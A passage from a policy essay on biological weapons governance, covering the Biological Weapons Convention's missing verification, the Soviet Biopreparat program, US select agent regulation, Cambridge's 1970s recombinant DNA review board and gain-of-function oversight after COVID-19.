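The United States accepted this weakness partly because it had already given up its biological weapons and saw little military value in them. It also still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack if the Soviet Union cheated.

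### The program behind the promise

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, and it broke the ban from the beginning. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people in what became the largest biological weapons program in history. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *Book Details Soviet Plans To Wage Germ Warfare With Designer Strains*, Soviet plans for all-out war included spreading plagues in American cities to kill survivors of the nuclear bombs.

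The first serious clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took the hospital records. The American government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but couldn't send anyone to investigate. Many Western scientists, including Meselson, thought the meat story was plausible.

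Better evidence came from people inside the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. His account led to private American and British protests, and then to visits to some of the sites in 1991. In 1992 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Meselson, who had been wrong about the cause, took a team to the city and helped settle the question. The team found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden for years showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax.

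The world learned about the Soviet program about twenty years after it began, through an accident, two defectors, a change of government and some persistent doctors. Soviet citizens could do nothing about it in the meantime, even though people living near the laboratory had died. The treaty was permanent, but that did not restrain a government that could break it without being caught.

Inspections might not have exposed the whole Soviet program. Biopreparat had a convincing cover, and nuclear inspectors later missed a secret program in Iraq. But regular visits would have made the Soviet program harder to hide. They might also have reduced the suspicion that helped keep it going. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

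The CIA committed a much smaller breach. In 1975 a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies revealed that the CIA had kept a small supply of shellfish toxin that should have been destroyed under Nixon's order. This did not breach the treaty, because its deadline for destroying stocks was still three months away. Early the next year, the heads of the federal departments certified to the president that they had met that deadline. An elected legislature with the power to demand documents had uncovered the CIA's violation within about five years.

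### The protocol that Washington refused

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many countries have never sent them regularly. After the Soviet revelations, the members tried to write a verification protocol. Negotiations began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare relevant sites and accept visits to some of them, and it would have created an international organization that could investigate suspected violations.

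The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheater and that visits could expose trade secrets and biodefense research. That September the *New York Times* reported that government agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb as part of what they considered defensive work. Another country might well have seen this as a violation, so the administration had a strong interest in avoiding visits, whatever it thought of their value. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement.

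Meselson, who had been part of an American delegation to the talks, blames the drug industry's trade association for their collapse. He says it assumed factory visits would be bad for business, while the chemical industry had lent experts to help design inspections for the treaty against chemical weapons. Afterward he had lunch with Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, who told him he would have welcomed verification because the valuable secrets in his business were not in the factories.

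Vagelos was one retired executive and couldn't speak for the industry. He also said that companies would not open their research laboratories, and a small weapons project would more likely be in a laboratory than in a pill factory. His remark still suggests that a narrower set of visits was possible, and that an association helped to prevent it while acting for companies it may not have consulted.

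Experts still disagree on whether verification could work. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some now believe it is impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons program. This is a good reason not to expect certainty but a weaker reason to reject inspections, since governments find the International Atomic Energy Agency's work useful even though it can't offer certainty either.

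### The promise of an AI verification system

On September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump surprised the UN General Assembly by saying his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention, "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) reported this as a plan to create such a system. It sounded like a major change, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

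*A very thin gruel, indeed*, a January 2026 essay from The Trench by a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, found that neither the White House nor the State Department had published anything to explain the proposal. The president had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it. The United States also submitted no working paper on the subject when members met in December 2025 to discuss strengthening the treaty.

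The United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI might help countries with their yearly reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks earlier or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He also said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but when he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he didn't connect it with AI. His colleagues barely mentioned verification, and the speakers avoided a question about how anyone would know that such a system worked.

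Fluegel had urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content. That was reasonable advice in early December, when a president who distrusts international institutions had just shown interest in one of them. But AI can't make up for the treaty's lack of inspections. Even if a program found suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific papers, somebody would still have to visit the laboratory, and governments would have to agree in advance to let them in.

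### Five days left in Geneva

A more serious effort began in 2022, when the ninth review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific advice, and help for poorer countries that want to use biology for peaceful purposes. It hoped to finish in December 2025 but did not. The annual meeting of members that followed lasted only a day because Russia blocked its agenda.

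The negotiators hope to set up two permanent mechanisms, one to assess new science and one to organize international cooperation. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a running account of the talks by the researcher Richard Guthrie, describes a February dispute over how long the mechanisms should last. Some delegates wanted every review conference to renew them, while others wanted them to continue until a conference decided to end them. Because the conferences need consensus, a single government could end the mechanisms under the first rule by blocking renewal, or keep them in place under the second by blocking a decision to end them. In 1995, Indonesia and its partners proposed a rule similar to the second for the nuclear treaty, but theirs would have let a simple majority end the treaty.

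Delegates also disagreed about whether scientific experts had to reach consensus or could report that they were divided. The second option seems clearly better, because a scientific finding isn't a bargain between governments and a report that conceals disagreement is of little use. Another question was whether the annual meetings could make decisions that a review conference had failed to make. Members had allowed this once, after the 2016 conference couldn't agree on a program of work. Without that power, a single objection could stall the new mechanisms for five years.

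By the end of the August session, delegates had formally or informally agreed to 93.5 percent of the draft report, including almost all of the text on what future discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Even full agreement would mostly lead to more negotiation, because an earlier draft proposed another working group to develop measures that might or might not be legally binding.

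The hardest disputes were over export controls, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* says that countries remained deeply divided over them. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, which the treaty promises for peaceful purposes. Others insist on their right to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon. Both sides can cite the treaty. Many developing countries have little reason to accept more inspection if they get nothing in return.

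Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie thinks members might then be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. He reports that a few delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and he himself suggests the Geneva Protocol. The protocol bans only the use of the weapons, so it would avoid the argument about sharing technology, but it wouldn't help anyone discover a secret stockpile.

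The working group's last session opened on December 7, 2026, with five days to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates in a video address to reach consensus and warned that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The members' annual meeting is due on December 14–16. Any recommendations will then go to the tenth review conference in 2027, where every member will have another chance to object.

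### Why hardly anyone defends the weapons

No government today says that it has biological weapons or wants them. The treaty calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", one of the few claims about weapons that almost every country is prepared to sign. Even the Soviet Union never claimed a right to its biological weapons program. It went to great trouble to hide the program, which suggests that its leaders expected other countries to be appalled. The ban probably has more sociological legitimacy than any of the nuclear rules.

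Part of the reason is that no member can complain that others kept the weapons it gave up. The ban is also easy to obey if most armed forces don't want the weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and may infect the attacker. He thinks AI makes more sophisticated weapons easier to design but doesn't remove these disincentives.

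Lewis overstates how rarely people have used biological weapons. Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. His argument also applies better to a government with a country to protect than to a small group that doesn't care whom it infects. If technology does make the weapons easier to control, governments that gave them up as useless will lose their reason for abstaining, but those that find them abhorrent will keep theirs. It is hard to know how many governments belong to each group, because they all signed the same text.

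The weak institutions have probably helped make the treaty popular. Joining requires almost nothing of a government, since no one will inspect it or check its reports. A stricter treaty might have had fewer than 189 members, and the missing ones might have been those that mattered most. Wide membership is therefore poor evidence that countries are complying. The US State Department has said for several years that it believes Russia and North Korea have offensive programs.

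When asked in his interview whether more countries would have built biological weapons without the treaty, Meselson called the question very difficult. He thinks the limiting step is the decision to have the weapons, which comes before any laboratory work. A ban that makes the weapons disreputable could prevent that decision even if it provides no way to detect the work, but nobody can count how many programs such a ban has prevented.

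Moral agreement is less helpful when governments accuse each other. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons program, and made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the treaty. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and other governments found the evidence unconvincing. Russia asked the Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The treaty had no inspectors of its own to visit the laboratories and report what they found.

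## American controls on select biological agents

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves each member to police its own laboratories. The United States keeps a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, which includes anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Laboratories that possess, use or transfer them must register with the federal government, undergo vetting and accept unannounced inspections. Congress could repeal these controls by an ordinary vote, so they are not entrenched. They are insulated because Congress has delegated to two departments the power to write the list and decide who may work with the agents, and because information about which laboratories hold which agents is kept secret.

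### Three laws in seven years

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a private supplier. The supplier became suspicious when Harris complained about slow delivery, and police found the vials unopened in his car. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) points out that no law prohibited anyone from buying plague. Harris pleaded guilty only to wire fraud, because he had passed off his house as a laboratory.

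Congress responded in April 1996 with an antiterrorism law that directed the Department of Health and Human Services to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories. The department gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC officials met a task force of the American Society for Microbiology within a week of presenting their plan to the Senate, and the society asked more than 11,000 members for comments. According to Morse, who helped lead the committee behind the plan, the final rule included many of the scientists' suggestions. The first list, in 1997, had 42 agents and toxins.

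A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it didn't have to tell anyone. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed deadly anthrax letters to news organizations and two senators, infecting 22 people. When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the strain in the letters, the CDC knew only about those that had sent or received it since 1997.

The USA PATRIOT Act, signed that October, barred several groups from possessing select agents, including people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. The act also made it a crime to possess any biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

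In June 2002, a third law required laboratories to register possession as well as transfers, and the government to vet everyone with access. It also directed the Department of Agriculture to list agents that threaten animals and crops. Congress passed it almost unanimously, by 425 to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate.

Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the government expected the new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Far fewer stayed in the field, with just over 400 facilities registered at the end of 2012 and 230 in 2024.

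Unlike the United States, Germany passed no new security law after its own anthrax scares in 2001, which were all hoaxes. It relied on general safety laws, including one from 1900 that requires scientists to have suitable training and a state license before they work with dangerous pathogens.

### Who writes the list

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* section requires the health department to consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can treat or prevent the illness. The department must also consult outside scientific experts, including some in children's health. The agriculture department gives more weight to economic damage and trade. The two departments jointly regulate agents that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax.

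Both departments must review their lists at least every two years, and anyone may comment on a proposed change. But the committee that advises the CDC on the list is made up of federal employees, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Seeks Comments on Bioterror Select Agents List* (2010). Outsiders don't take part in its discussions.

The reviews have taken much longer than two years. In January 2016 the departments proposed removing several agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. The CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2020) records that this proposal received 35 public comments and that the department decided a year later to make no changes. The department raised the question again in 2020 and made a new proposal in January 2024.

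The latest revision took effect on January 16, 2025. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) reports that the departments removed five agents: the three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a pathogen of corn and sugarcane. They also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, the group with the strictest security rules. In response to public comments, the health department dropped a plan to take the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1.

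Removing *Brucella* took nine years from the first proposal. The health department can add an agent much faster. In November 2021 it listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of two coronaviruses with immediate effect and invited comments afterwards. This difference makes some sense, because failing to list a dangerous agent could lead to deaths, while listing one unnecessarily mostly wastes time and money. But the delay in removing *Brucella* may also have harmed health. The agriculture department's inspection service, APHIS (2024), said that lifting the restrictions would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics" for the animal diseases concerned.

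### What a laboratory has to do

A university that wants to study a select agent first appoints a "responsible official", who must be physically present at the site and is responsible for its compliance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*, the university applies to one of the two departments for a certificate that covers named agents, specific activities and a single location. It needs written plans for security, safety and emergencies. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the university must get permission before changing anything it covers.

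Everyone who will have access to the agents gives personal details to the Justice Department, which checks them against criminal, immigration and national security databases. The health or agriculture department then refuses access or grants it for up to three years. Someone who loses an appeal within the health department can go to court, but the government may show the judge secret evidence that the person never sees.

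Inspectors can arrive without warning and copy any relevant records. If a laboratory loses an agent or discovers a theft, it must notify the program and the police immediately, even if it later recovers the material. It must also report any release that exposes a worker or gets past the main containment barriers. A full written report is due within seven days. Staff can report problems anonymously to the departments' inspectors general. The 2002 law allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, and some violations can also bring criminal charges.

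The 2002 law bars the agencies from releasing, under the Freedom of Information Act, records that show which laboratories have which agents or how they protect them. U.S. Congress (2002) backdated the ban to 1996, so it covered records that laboratories had already filed. The ban sensibly keeps this information from thieves, but it also covers every notice of a theft, loss or release. A family living next to a laboratory therefore can't use a Freedom of Information request to find out whether an agent escaped last year. The law allows the agencies to publish statistics and gives them no right to withhold anything from Congress.

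### Research became more expensive

The best-known attempt to measure the controls' effect on science is a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues, which Morse summarizes. They interviewed scientists, counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and compared the counts with federal research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't on the select agent list.

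| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive. The cost of *Klebsiella* papers also rose, which suggests that part of this increase was unrelated to the rules. After adjusting for that rise, an anthrax paper cost nearly four times as much as before, and an Ebola paper about one and a half times as much. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of regulation, because biodefense funding rose sharply after 2001 and some of it paid for animal studies in high-security laboratories, which cost far more per paper than bench work.

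The total number of papers rose, and more institutions took part. New scientists joined the field, but many didn't stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The laws therefore didn't drive scientists out of the field as some had feared, although they clearly slowed the work.

Elizabeth Casman, one of the researchers, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists had to record the exact volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist who called the regulations "the price of doing business", waited a month for access to her laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months, partly because the Army had added its own rules.

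Most of her colleagues seem to have agreed. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of researchers said the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. The rules had gained sociological legitimacy among the researchers who had to follow them, even though they disliked the paperwork.

It is much harder to measure what the rules prevented. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, of a package that the FBI believes a shipping company destroyed. That is a good record, but no comparable figures exist from before the rules. The controls also have a gap, because many listed agents occur in nature and a trained person might not need to steal them.

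### Thirty missing vials

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a well-known plague researcher at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to the city. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it and said the agents had misled him into signing. Prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI, then added charges of smuggling and mishandling plague samples and of cheating his university out of money from drug trials. By trial he faced 69 counts.

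The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of most of the other plague charges. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 concerning money and three concerning a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export license or a proper label. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

The heads of two of the national academies had written to the attorney general that the case might discourage scientists from doing research the country needed. Several Nobel laureates also publicly supported Butler. Many scientists believed that prosecutors had added the financial charges because the case about the vials was weak. The jury did convict him on the financial charges, but the government would probably never have looked at his contracts if he hadn't reported the missing vials.

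This matters because the program depends on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. Even before the trial, a graduate student in Connecticut had faced charges under the 2001 law for keeping old anthrax-infected tissue in a freezer. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described a "note of fear" in the voices of prominent scientists after the first prosecutions. Many researchers in the later survey also worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers. A scientist who has seen what happened to Butler may well recount the vials quietly before reporting that any are missing.

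### A suspect inside the fence

The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, over the anthrax letters. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. That August, the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, who had developed anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had died by suicide a week earlier, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

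The FBI's case rested partly on genetic tests that matched the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee, which the FBI had asked to review the science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but couldn't prove it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported in 2014 that the FBI hadn't properly established how reliable the tests were. Neither review cleared Ivins. The FBI also relied on his unexplained late nights in the laboratory and his attempts to mislead investigators, and an outside panel of psychiatrists and other specialists found the circumstantial case persuasive. Some of his colleagues and several members of Congress still doubted his guilt.

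If the FBI was right about Ivins, the rules of 2001 and 2002 were aimed mainly at the wrong people. He was a trusted insider in a government laboratory, and he kept his access to anthrax under the new vetting system until late 2007. The database checks covered convictions and links to terrorism, but he had no criminal record, and nobody checked the medical files that recorded his serious psychiatric problems.

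The White House was considering tighter screening, and the National Academies (2009) had three and a half months to advise on it. Their committee, led by the microbiologist Rita Colwell, warned that some proposed security measures might only make research harder without making it safer. It preferred to encourage a "culture of trust and responsibility", in which colleagues would notice and report worrying behavior. It wanted to keep the existing background checks but let people with a disqualifying record explain the circumstances. It also recommended ranking the agents by risk and no longer counting vials, because bacteria multiply and a thief could take a trace without changing the count. (By that reasoning, Butler's 30 vials were never a good measure of the danger.)

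The committee also asked for a permanent advisory body of outside scientists and laboratory directors, with federal officials attending only by virtue of their jobs. This would have given the affected scientists a regular role in overseeing the program.

President Barack Obama accepted some of this advice in July 2010, when he ordered the departments to rank the agents. A federal panel chose 13 for the new Tier 1. But the new rules mostly added requirements for Tier 1 agents, such as continuing checks on employees' suitability and three physical barriers around the agents, and did little to relax those for less dangerous agents. The order also created an advisory panel of federal officials, not the outside scientists the committee had wanted. Officials still decided how strict the rules would be, though scientists had influenced how the government sorted the agents.

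### Live anthrax in the mail

In June 2014 the CDC announced that one of its laboratories had sent live anthrax bacteria to colleagues who thought the bacteria were dead and who weren't wearing the right protection. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Weeks later, workers clearing out a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, some of it still alive. An international agreement allowed only two laboratories in the world to keep the virus. The CDC then disclosed that it had also shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain of bird flu, and that its staff had taken weeks to tell senior managers.

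The CDC was supposed to enforce the rules at other institutions. Its director, Thomas Frieden, closed two of the agency's laboratories, temporarily stopped shipments from its most secure ones, and appeared before an angry House subcommittee.

A larger failure emerged in May 2015, when a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. The Defense Department eventually traced such shipments to 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, over more than a decade. The select-agent rules hadn't prevented this because they exempted samples labeled as dead. In January 2017 the departments closed much of this gap by requiring laboratories to prove that their methods of killing an agent work and to report unexplained failures.

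That same May, *USA Today* published an investigation that counted hundreds of accidents at American laboratories and described how officials had used the 2002 law to hide the names of the labs with the worst records. A White House review recommended telling the public more. In June 2016 the program released its first annual report, according to the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. The reports give totals and trends without naming laboratories, so neighbors still can't learn which incidents happened near them.

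An earlier case suggests that public records laws can expose violations that federal inspections miss. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory, and the university didn't report it as the law required. Federal inspections missed the infection, but the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, discovered it the following year through the Texas public records law. Federal officials then suspended the university's select-agent research, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

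Congress also asked whether the program could regulate its own departments. The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* describes a GAO investigation published in October 2017 that found a lack of independent oversight. The health and agriculture departments run some of the laboratories they regulate, a conflict of interest much like the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The departments have reduced this conflict by letting the agriculture department inspect the CDC's laboratories, but Congress hasn't created a separate regulator.

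Scientists have influenced the select-agent rules mainly through their professional societies and written comments. The public has had hardly any direct influence and has relied on journalists and congressional investigators to find out what went wrong. People living near a reactor can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a hearing, but a laboratory's neighbors have no right under the select-agent rules to challenge its registration.

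Boston residents sued under state environmental law over a high-security laboratory that Boston University was building in a crowded part of the city. In 2007 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that the state's environmental review had been inadequate. A later federal study found the risk to the neighborhood very low, but the city didn't approve work there with the most dangerous pathogens until December 2017. The residents may therefore have delayed useful research for little gain in safety, though they did get a much fuller account of the risk than the university had first offered.

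## Public control of genetic engineering and gain-of-function research

About thirty years before Boston's residents went to court, the Cambridge city council halted some genetic research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until a board of residents could study it. Federal rules on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits, have also stayed open to political revision. Three presidents' administrations have changed them since 2014 without needing a vote in Congress. The dispute is over work that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

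### What the scientists settled at Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally create a new germ. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, built on their plan in guidelines it issued the following year.

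The organizers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Critics said the scientists had asked only how to do the experiments safely, not whether to do them or who should decide. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, wanted the people most at risk, such as laboratory technicians, to have a say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

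Berg replied that the omission was deliberate, because the meeting lasted less than four days, the urgent question was whether the experiments could make people sick, and the other uses were still speculative. He also noted that journalists had attended. He was probably right that nobody could have settled the ethics of altering humans in that time. But his reply doesn't fully answer Kennedy, because it was already urgent to decide who should accept the risk of an escaped organism, and people living near the laboratories had no part in the meeting.

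### A jury of Cambridge residents

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a laboratory at P3, the third of the NIH's four containment levels. Some of its biologists objected, and a local weekly reported the dispute. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, presided over a public hearing on June 23, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

The local newspaper Cambridge Day (2026) reports that Vellucci warned of something that might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", and that protesters carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered in probabilities, which reassured few people. There were Nobel laureates on both sides of the debate.

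After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on research at the two highest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The universities complied, and the council later extended the pause. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that the scientists' willingness to stop unintentionally led people to think the work really was dangerous.

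The City of Cambridge (1976) left the choice of a review board to its manager, James Sullivan, who explained his reasoning in a letter to the council. He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because disagreement among scientists was the reason the city had to decide, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find a knowledgeable one who hadn't already taken a side. He also worried that people with an interest in the experiments would control the experiments.

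Sullivan named eight residents, including the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, two former city councillors and a nun from a Catholic hospital. None had done biological research, but several had medical jobs or political experience, so they were not a random sample of the city.

Sullivan asked the board only whether the proposed research might harm public health in Cambridge, which was much the same narrow question the scientists at Asilomar had considered. The residents on the board could hire consultants and request documents from the universities, but they couldn't force anyone to cooperate and could only advise the health commissioner.

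The board met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from each side, as a jury would. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favored the research made the more polished case and that the existing data supported them. In December the members unanimously recommended allowing the work under the NIH's guidelines, with some extra precautions. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, still opposed it. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that Vellucci asked for another 90 days of delay and the council gave him 30.

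On February 7, 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. It then passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) nine to none, with Vellucci in favor. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train their staff, monitor workers' health and report any unusual illness to the city. Each university's safety committee had to include a representative of the technicians and at least one outsider approved by the city's health board. This partly addressed Science for the People's complaint about Asilomar. A new city committee reviewed every proposal and visited the laboratories. The fine for violations was only $200 a day, but the city could close the laboratory.

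The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments. If the NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment than in 1976, a Cambridge laboratory could use the lower standard only if the city committee approved. Federal law displaced Washington State's votes on nuclear waste, but not this local rule. In 1977 Congress considered several bills on genetic engineering, some of which would have limited local control, but passed none.

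### What happened to research in Cambridge

The pause lasted seven months, and Harvard lost at least one prominent scientist because of it. Tom Maniatis, a molecular biologist, took his work elsewhere and soon settled in California. In 1978 Walter Gilbert, another Harvard biologist, was trying to make human insulin in bacteria. Federal guidelines put his experiment in the strictest class, which Cambridge had banned, so he took his team to a military laboratory in England, but a company in California made the insulin first.

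The rules didn't drive the field away for long. In November 1980 the council revived the review board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city then gave companies stricter rules than the universities had. Biogen, a genetic engineering company, opened a laboratory there soon afterwards, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says companies valued clear rules and a city government that understood their work. He may be right, though Harvard and MIT would surely have attracted companies anyway. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research.

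The Cambridge board settled a bitter argument, and even the mayor who wanted a ban accepted the result. But the hazard turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. The research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. We therefore can't learn from this case whether a board of residents would have recognized a real danger that most scientists had dismissed. The residents also expected the risks to fall mainly on themselves. A virus that could cause a pandemic would put the whole world at risk, so a single city's approval would mean much less.

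### The funder as judge

In 2011 two NIH-funded projects on bird flu raised that fear. A federal advisory board first asked the researchers to leave details out of their papers, then supported publishing revised versions. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped the most controversial work for about a year, much as biologists had done before Asilomar.

In October 2014, after accidents that year with anthrax and smallpox at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for certain studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that the NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions. The Congressional Research Service couldn't determine with certainty which of the 36 projects first identified had stopped.

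In January 2017 the Obama White House told agencies how to review such work before funding it. The Department of Health and Human Services created a review system that December, during Donald Trump's first term, and the NIH lifted the pause. No other agency set up its own system.

The health department's panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next several years. It didn't publish its members' names or its deliberations. In 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby publicly criticized this secrecy after the panel approved more work on bird flu. The NIH decided which proposals the panel would see, so officials who wanted to support a project could decide whether anyone else had to review it. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the department's criteria for referring a project were too vague.

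### COVID-19 and the loss of trust

The best-known dispute over those criteria concerned an NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics thought both the pause and the 2017 review should have covered the project, but the NIH concluded that neither did. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, then the NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the general sense of the term, but not as the rules defined it. Both statements can be true, but people who had heard officials flatly deny funding such research had reason to feel misled.

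Nobody has shown that the project caused the pandemic. Many virologists think the evidence points to animals sold at a market in Wuhan. In December 2024 the subcommittee's Republican majority concluded that COVID-19 had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while its Democrats said that both explanations remained plausible. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.

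Some scientists made the problem worse. In February 2020, a group of them signed a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus didn't have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who ran the EcoHealth Alliance, had helped organize the letter, which didn't mention his organization's work with the Wuhan institute. The journal published a fuller disclosure in 2021. Congressional investigators later released messages showing that some scientists had privately taken a laboratory origin seriously shortly before they dismissed it in an influential paper. They say new evidence changed their minds. Daszak's undisclosed interest would be a good reason for distrust even if the virus came from an animal.

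Public suspicion that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory probably grew between 2020 and 2023, but by less than a direct comparison of polls would suggest. In March 2020, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the virus had most likely come about naturally or been made in a laboratory, on purpose or by accident. About 43 percent chose nature and 29 percent chose one of the laboratory answers. In March 2023, Quinnipiac University asked whether a laboratory leak or a natural transfer from animals had caused the pandemic, and 64 percent chose the leak. The questions aren't equivalent, because a natural virus could leak from a laboratory that was only studying it.

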